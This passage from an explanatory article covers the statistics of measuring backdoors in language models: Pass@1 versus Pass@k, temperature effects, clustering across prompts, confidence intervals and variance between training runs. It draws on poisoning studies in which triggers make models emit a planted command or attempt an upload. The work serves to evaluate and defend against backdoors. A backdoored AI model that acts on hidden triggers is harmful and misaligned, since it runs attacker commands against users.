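They might still disagree about how much of the curve matters. A return after 50,000 steps matters little to a developer who will train for 2,000 steps and release the model, but it matters more if customers will continue the training. No finite run can rule out a later return, so a claim of removal should include the range of steps over which it held, such as "below 2% from step 1,000 to step 8,000".

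## How many answers are sampled and which figure is reported

At the end of training, the rare-character trigger made Hu and colleagues' largest model produce the planted command at least once on 10.5% of prompts, but in only 1.8% of answers. Both figures come from the same saved answers. The team sampled 32 answers to each prompt, and a prompt counted toward the 10.5% even if only one of its answers contained the command. Someone who saw only the 1.8% might call the backdoor nearly gone.

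### Pass@1 and Pass@k

Pass@1 is the share of all answers that show the backdoor behaviour, which estimates how often a single use goes wrong. Pass@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k answers shows the behaviour, which estimates how often repeated use of the same prompt goes wrong at least once. The names come from tests of ability, where a "pass" is a solved problem.

The formula for repeated encounters with a trigger also applies to repeated answers. With pᵢ for the chance that one answer to prompt i shows the behaviour, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give it as

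Pass@k for prompt i = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Pass@k for a prompt is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers succeeds. Pass@k for a test set is the average over its prompts, so it depends on how the successes are spread across them. Suppose two cooking assistants both rhyme in 5% of their answers about copper kettles. The first has a 5% chance of rhyming on every question. The second always rhymes on 5% of the questions and never on the rest. Pass@1 is 5% for both, but Pass@32 is 81% for the first and 5% for the second.

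*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison of two ways to elicit harmful answers, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 tries at each prompt, and the other had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers. The paper likens mixing these two measures to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

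Pass@k also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 prompts at various temperatures. The share of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose with temperature. More randomness gave a small chance of a harmful answer to prompts that had almost none at lower temperatures. A Pass@k figure therefore means little without both k and the temperature. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in their tests.

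### The results stage by stage

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds, but trained the clean control models only once per size. After every stage, they tested each model on 1,000 prompts with the rare-character trigger or 995 with the file-path trigger. The control models never produced the command.

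The table gives averages over the three training runs, with Pass@32 first and Pass@1 second.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 0.4% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 0.2% | 3.9% / 0.3% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 1.1% / 0.0% | 6.8% / 0.8% | 6.9% / 0.8% | 4.0% / 0.4% |
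| Rare characters | 4 billion | 0.4% / 0.0% | 13.1% / 2.2% | 13.8% / 2.3% | 10.5% / 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% / 0.3% | 14.2% / 0.7% | 15.4% / 0.8% | 13.1% / 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% / 0.1% | 55.9% / 14.1% | 56.0% / 13.6% | 51.9% / 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% / 3.8% | 92.0% / 48.7% | 91.3% / 48.3% | 92.7% / 50.9% |

In the largest model, the file-path trigger's Pass@32 rose from 30.2% to 92.0% during supervised fine-tuning. The measured effect began low and grew, so "persistence" here can't mean that part of an initially strong effect remained. The 30.2% is the average of three runs, which scored 1.3%, 85.0% and, as calculated from that average, about 4%. In the two low-scoring runs, a test straight after pretraining would have almost missed a backdoor that later worked on more than 80% of prompts.

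Pass@32 can also understate how much a backdoor has weakened. During reinforcement learning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's Pass@32 for the file-path trigger fell from 56.0% to 51.9%, a relative drop of 7%, while its Pass@1 fell from 13.6% to 10.9%, a relative drop of 20%. Pass@32 fell less because it barely changes on prompts where the trigger often works. If training cut the chance of a harmful answer to a prompt from 50% to 15%, Pass@32 would drop only from almost 100% to 99.4%.

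### Successes that cluster

If every prompt in every run had a 1.8% chance of producing the command, the rare-character trigger's Pass@32 in the largest model would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The observed figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in some runs, some prompts or both.

The published averages and ranges are enough to separate the effect of differences between runs from the effect of clustering among prompts. Pass@1 was about 0.2%, 1.2% and 4.0% in the three runs. If the successes in each run had been spread evenly over the prompts, Pass@32 would have been about 6%, 32% and 73%, or 37% on average. Differences between runs therefore account for about 7 points of the 34-point gap between 44% and 10.5%, and clustering among prompts accounts for the rest.

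This clustering is clearest in the strongest run, where the command appeared in 4.0% of answers but on only 20.0% of prompts. The prompts that produced it did so in about 6 of their 32 answers on average. Harmful answers also clustered with the file-path trigger, where 7.3% of prompts produced 32 harmless answers. Practically none would have done so if every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing a harmful answer each time.

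Pass@32 understates the risk from an attacker who can vary the context, because harmful commands cluster on certain prompts. Hu and colleagues chose the measure to reflect repeated encounters with the trigger, but it counts 32 attempts at the same task, and repeated encounters usually happen in different tasks. If an agent met the rare-character trigger in 32 randomly chosen prompts, the chance of at least one harmful command would be about 37%, averaged over the three runs, compared with a Pass@32 of 10.5%.

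Prompts that didn't produce the command in the test may still be unsafe. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of producing the command in each answer has a 3% chance of producing it at least once in 32 answers, but a 63% chance in 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a test can't measure chances smaller than one divided by the number of answers, and that Pass@k at high k depends on how many prompts have such small chances. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) used 10,000 answers per prompt to check forecasts of Pass@k.

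### What 100 prompts can show

Zhan and colleagues generated one answer to each of their 100 triggered prompts with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This removes randomness from the answers but can change the measured rate. If an assistant's first word decided whether it rhymed, and it had a 30% chance of choosing a rhyming opening on every kettle question, greedy decoding would always select the plain opening. The measured rate would be 0%, even though the backdoor works in almost a third of ordinary uses. If the chance were 60%, the measured rate would be 100%. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

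The small number of prompts adds uncertainty of its own. The usual 95% interval for a rate r measured on n prompts is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

If none of the sampled answers shows the behaviour, the usual 95% interval has zero width, as if the tester were certain that the behaviour never occurs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests of this size. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

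Zero successes in 100 prompts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%, because a backdoor with that rate would produce no successes in 100 independent tests about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit. The table applies this interval to some of Zhan and colleagues' results.

| Result | Successes in 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, trigger in first place, after fine-tuning | 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
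| 7 billion, first place, after fine-tuning | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 30 billion, random place, after fine-tuning | 7 | 3.4% to 13.7% |
| 30 billion, random place, after reinforcement learning | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 7 billion, random place, after fine-tuning | 20 | 13.3% to 28.9% |

The intervals for 7 and 8 successes overlap almost entirely, so that change shows nothing about the effect of reinforcement learning.

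The rise from 6% to 12% in the largest model, with the trigger in first place, needs more careful interpretation because both tests used the same 100 prompts. The strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts started producing the upload after reinforcement learning and how many stopped. If reinforcement learning had no consistent effect, a prompt whose result changed would be equally likely to have done either. The totals of 6 and 12 are consistent with several combinations of these changes.

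| Prompts that started | Prompts that stopped | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 12 | 6 | 24% |

The rise is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if no prompt changed in the opposite direction. Even then, it was one of twelve changes the team measured during reinforcement learning, six of them in models whose backdoors the team had deliberately strengthened. With twelve independent comparisons, the chance that at least one would reach the 3% level by luck could be about 30%. The rise is a reason to repeat the experiment with more prompts, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors.

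The rise from 51% to 70% in Zhan and colleagues' earlier experiment is much harder to attribute to the choice of prompts. Even in the least favourable case, where 49 prompts started producing the behaviour and 30 stopped, a split that uneven would have only about a 4% chance of occurring if changes in either direction were equally likely. However, the result still comes from one training run.

What counts as error depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Zhan and colleagues' largest model, tested with greedy decoding, attempted the upload on six more of those 100 prompts after reinforcement learning. That increase is certain for those prompts, but it might not appear on other prompts or after another training run.

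Miller recommends calculating how many prompts an experiment needs before running it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, a team would need about 350 prompts before training and another 350 after it. Using the same prompts both times usually reduces the number needed.

### Prompts, answers and training runs

Miller separates the variation between prompts from the variation between answers to the same prompt. With n prompts and K answers to each,

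variance of the measured rate = (variance between prompts + variance between answers ÷ K) ÷ n

Drawing more answers reduces only the second part, so beyond some point it hardly helps. Adding prompts reduces both.

Hu and colleagues' harmful answers clustered on a fifth of the prompts, so their 32,000 answers are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent would give the 4.0% in their strongest run a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, when the true standard error is at least 0.25 points. This mistake appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Testers can avoid this mistake by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together.

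Results here vary much more between training runs than between samples of prompts or answers, and sampling more of either would not reduce the variation between runs. The table gives the lowest and highest results from three runs after reinforcement learning.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.0% to 0.2% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.0% to 1.1% |
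| Rare characters | 4 billion | 3.8% to 20.0% | 0.2% to 4.0% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.0% to 1.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 24.4% to 83.5% | 1.5% to 25.7% |
| File path | 4 billion | 87.9% to 96.7% | 37.2% to 61.8% |

A team that trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model only once could have reported that the file-path trigger worked on a quarter of prompts or on five-sixths of them, depending on the run. For the rare-character trigger in the largest model, the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of about 1 percentage point to each run's Pass@32, but the runs differ by up to 16 points. A standard 95% interval for the average over all possible runs would be 10.5% plus or minus 21 points. This interval extends below zero, which is impossible for Pass@32 and a sign that three runs are too few for the formula.

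Comparing each run before and after reinforcement learning can still reveal a consistent change. For the same trigger and model, Pass@32 across three runs ranged from 6.9% to 24.2% before reinforcement learning and from 3.8% to 20.0% after it. The strongest run fell from 24.2% to 20.0%, and if the other two kept their order, they fell by about 3 points each. Three falls of similar size are better evidence that reinforcement learning slightly weakened this backdoor than the fall in the average, which could look like noise because the ranges overlap so much.

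The same approach works for prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In one comparison on 500 software problems, the difference between two models was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question and 3.5 when Wang averaged each question's results over five neighbouring checkpoints. Zhan and colleagues could apply this to the rise from 6% to 12%, though averaging would blur a sudden change. Wang also warns that even a smooth training curve can't show the error from choosing the questions if it is measured on one fixed set.

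Hu and colleagues' seed ranges include randomness from both planting the backdoor and the later training. Repeating only the later stages from one pretrained model would separate the two and take fairly little compute. Pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 processors, while the three later stages took about 17 hours in total on eight or fewer.

### One result in four wordings

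Researchers who agree on the measurements can still describe them in ways that suggest opposite conclusions. The table shows four ways of reporting the rare-character trigger's final result in the largest model. When Hu and colleagues replaced the trigger with a harmless identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers and for at most 1.0% of prompts.

| Wording | Using Pass@1 | Using Pass@32 | Verdict it suggests |
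|---|---|---|---|
| Final triggered rate | 1.8% | 10.5% | Nearly gone, or still a problem |
| Gap over the untriggered rate | At least 1.7 points | At least 9.5 points | A small or moderate effect |
| Ratio to the untriggered rate | At least 30 | At least 10 | A strong backdoor |
| Share retained since supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 80% | Training barely touched it |

The ratio is the easiest figure to inflate. Dividing the triggered Pass@32 of 10.5% by the untriggered Pass@1 of 0.06% gives 175, but this compares the best of 32 tries with a single try. A ratio also becomes unstable as the untriggered rate approaches zero. Zhan and colleagues found no uploads on 100 untriggered prompts, so their ratios have no finite value.

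The share retained depends on the starting point. Measured from the end of pretraining, when Pass@32 was 0.4%, the same backdoor retained about 2,600% of its strength. A weak backdoor can also have a high share, as with Cui and colleagues' persistence ratio. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model retained 20% of its original rate, compared with 82% here, but its trigger still worked in 20% of answers, compared with 1.8%. The final rate is the better measure of the risk to users, while the share retained better shows what the training did, provided the backdoor was working when the training began.

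### Data and rules that would settle the verdict

Many disagreements over sampling would end if teams published the number of harmful answers to each prompt, for each training run and stage. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't correct mismatched success rates afterwards without such detailed records. With c harmful answers among n, a reader can estimate Pass@k for any k up to n:

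Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, a prompt with 2 harmful answers out of 32 has an estimated Pass@8 of 44%. Two teams that used different values of k could then compare their results at the same k. The counts would also show which prompts changed between stages, information that is missing for the rise from 6% to 12%.

An evaluation needs several training runs because a developer trains a product once and could get an unlucky run. If safety training removed a backdoor in three runs out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, since at that rate three successes in a row would happen 5% of the time. Ten successes out of ten would lower that limit to 26%.

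The teams also need to fix the threshold, the value of k and the temperature before they see the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method with limits set in advance and a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't find a difference where none exists. For a backdoor, a team might call it removed in a given run if the whole 95% interval for Pass@1 is below 1%, surviving if the whole interval is above 1%, and undecided otherwise. A test with one answer to each of 100 prompts could never show removal under this rule, because the interval reaches 3.7% even with no harmful answers. The team would need about 380 prompts with no harmful answers.
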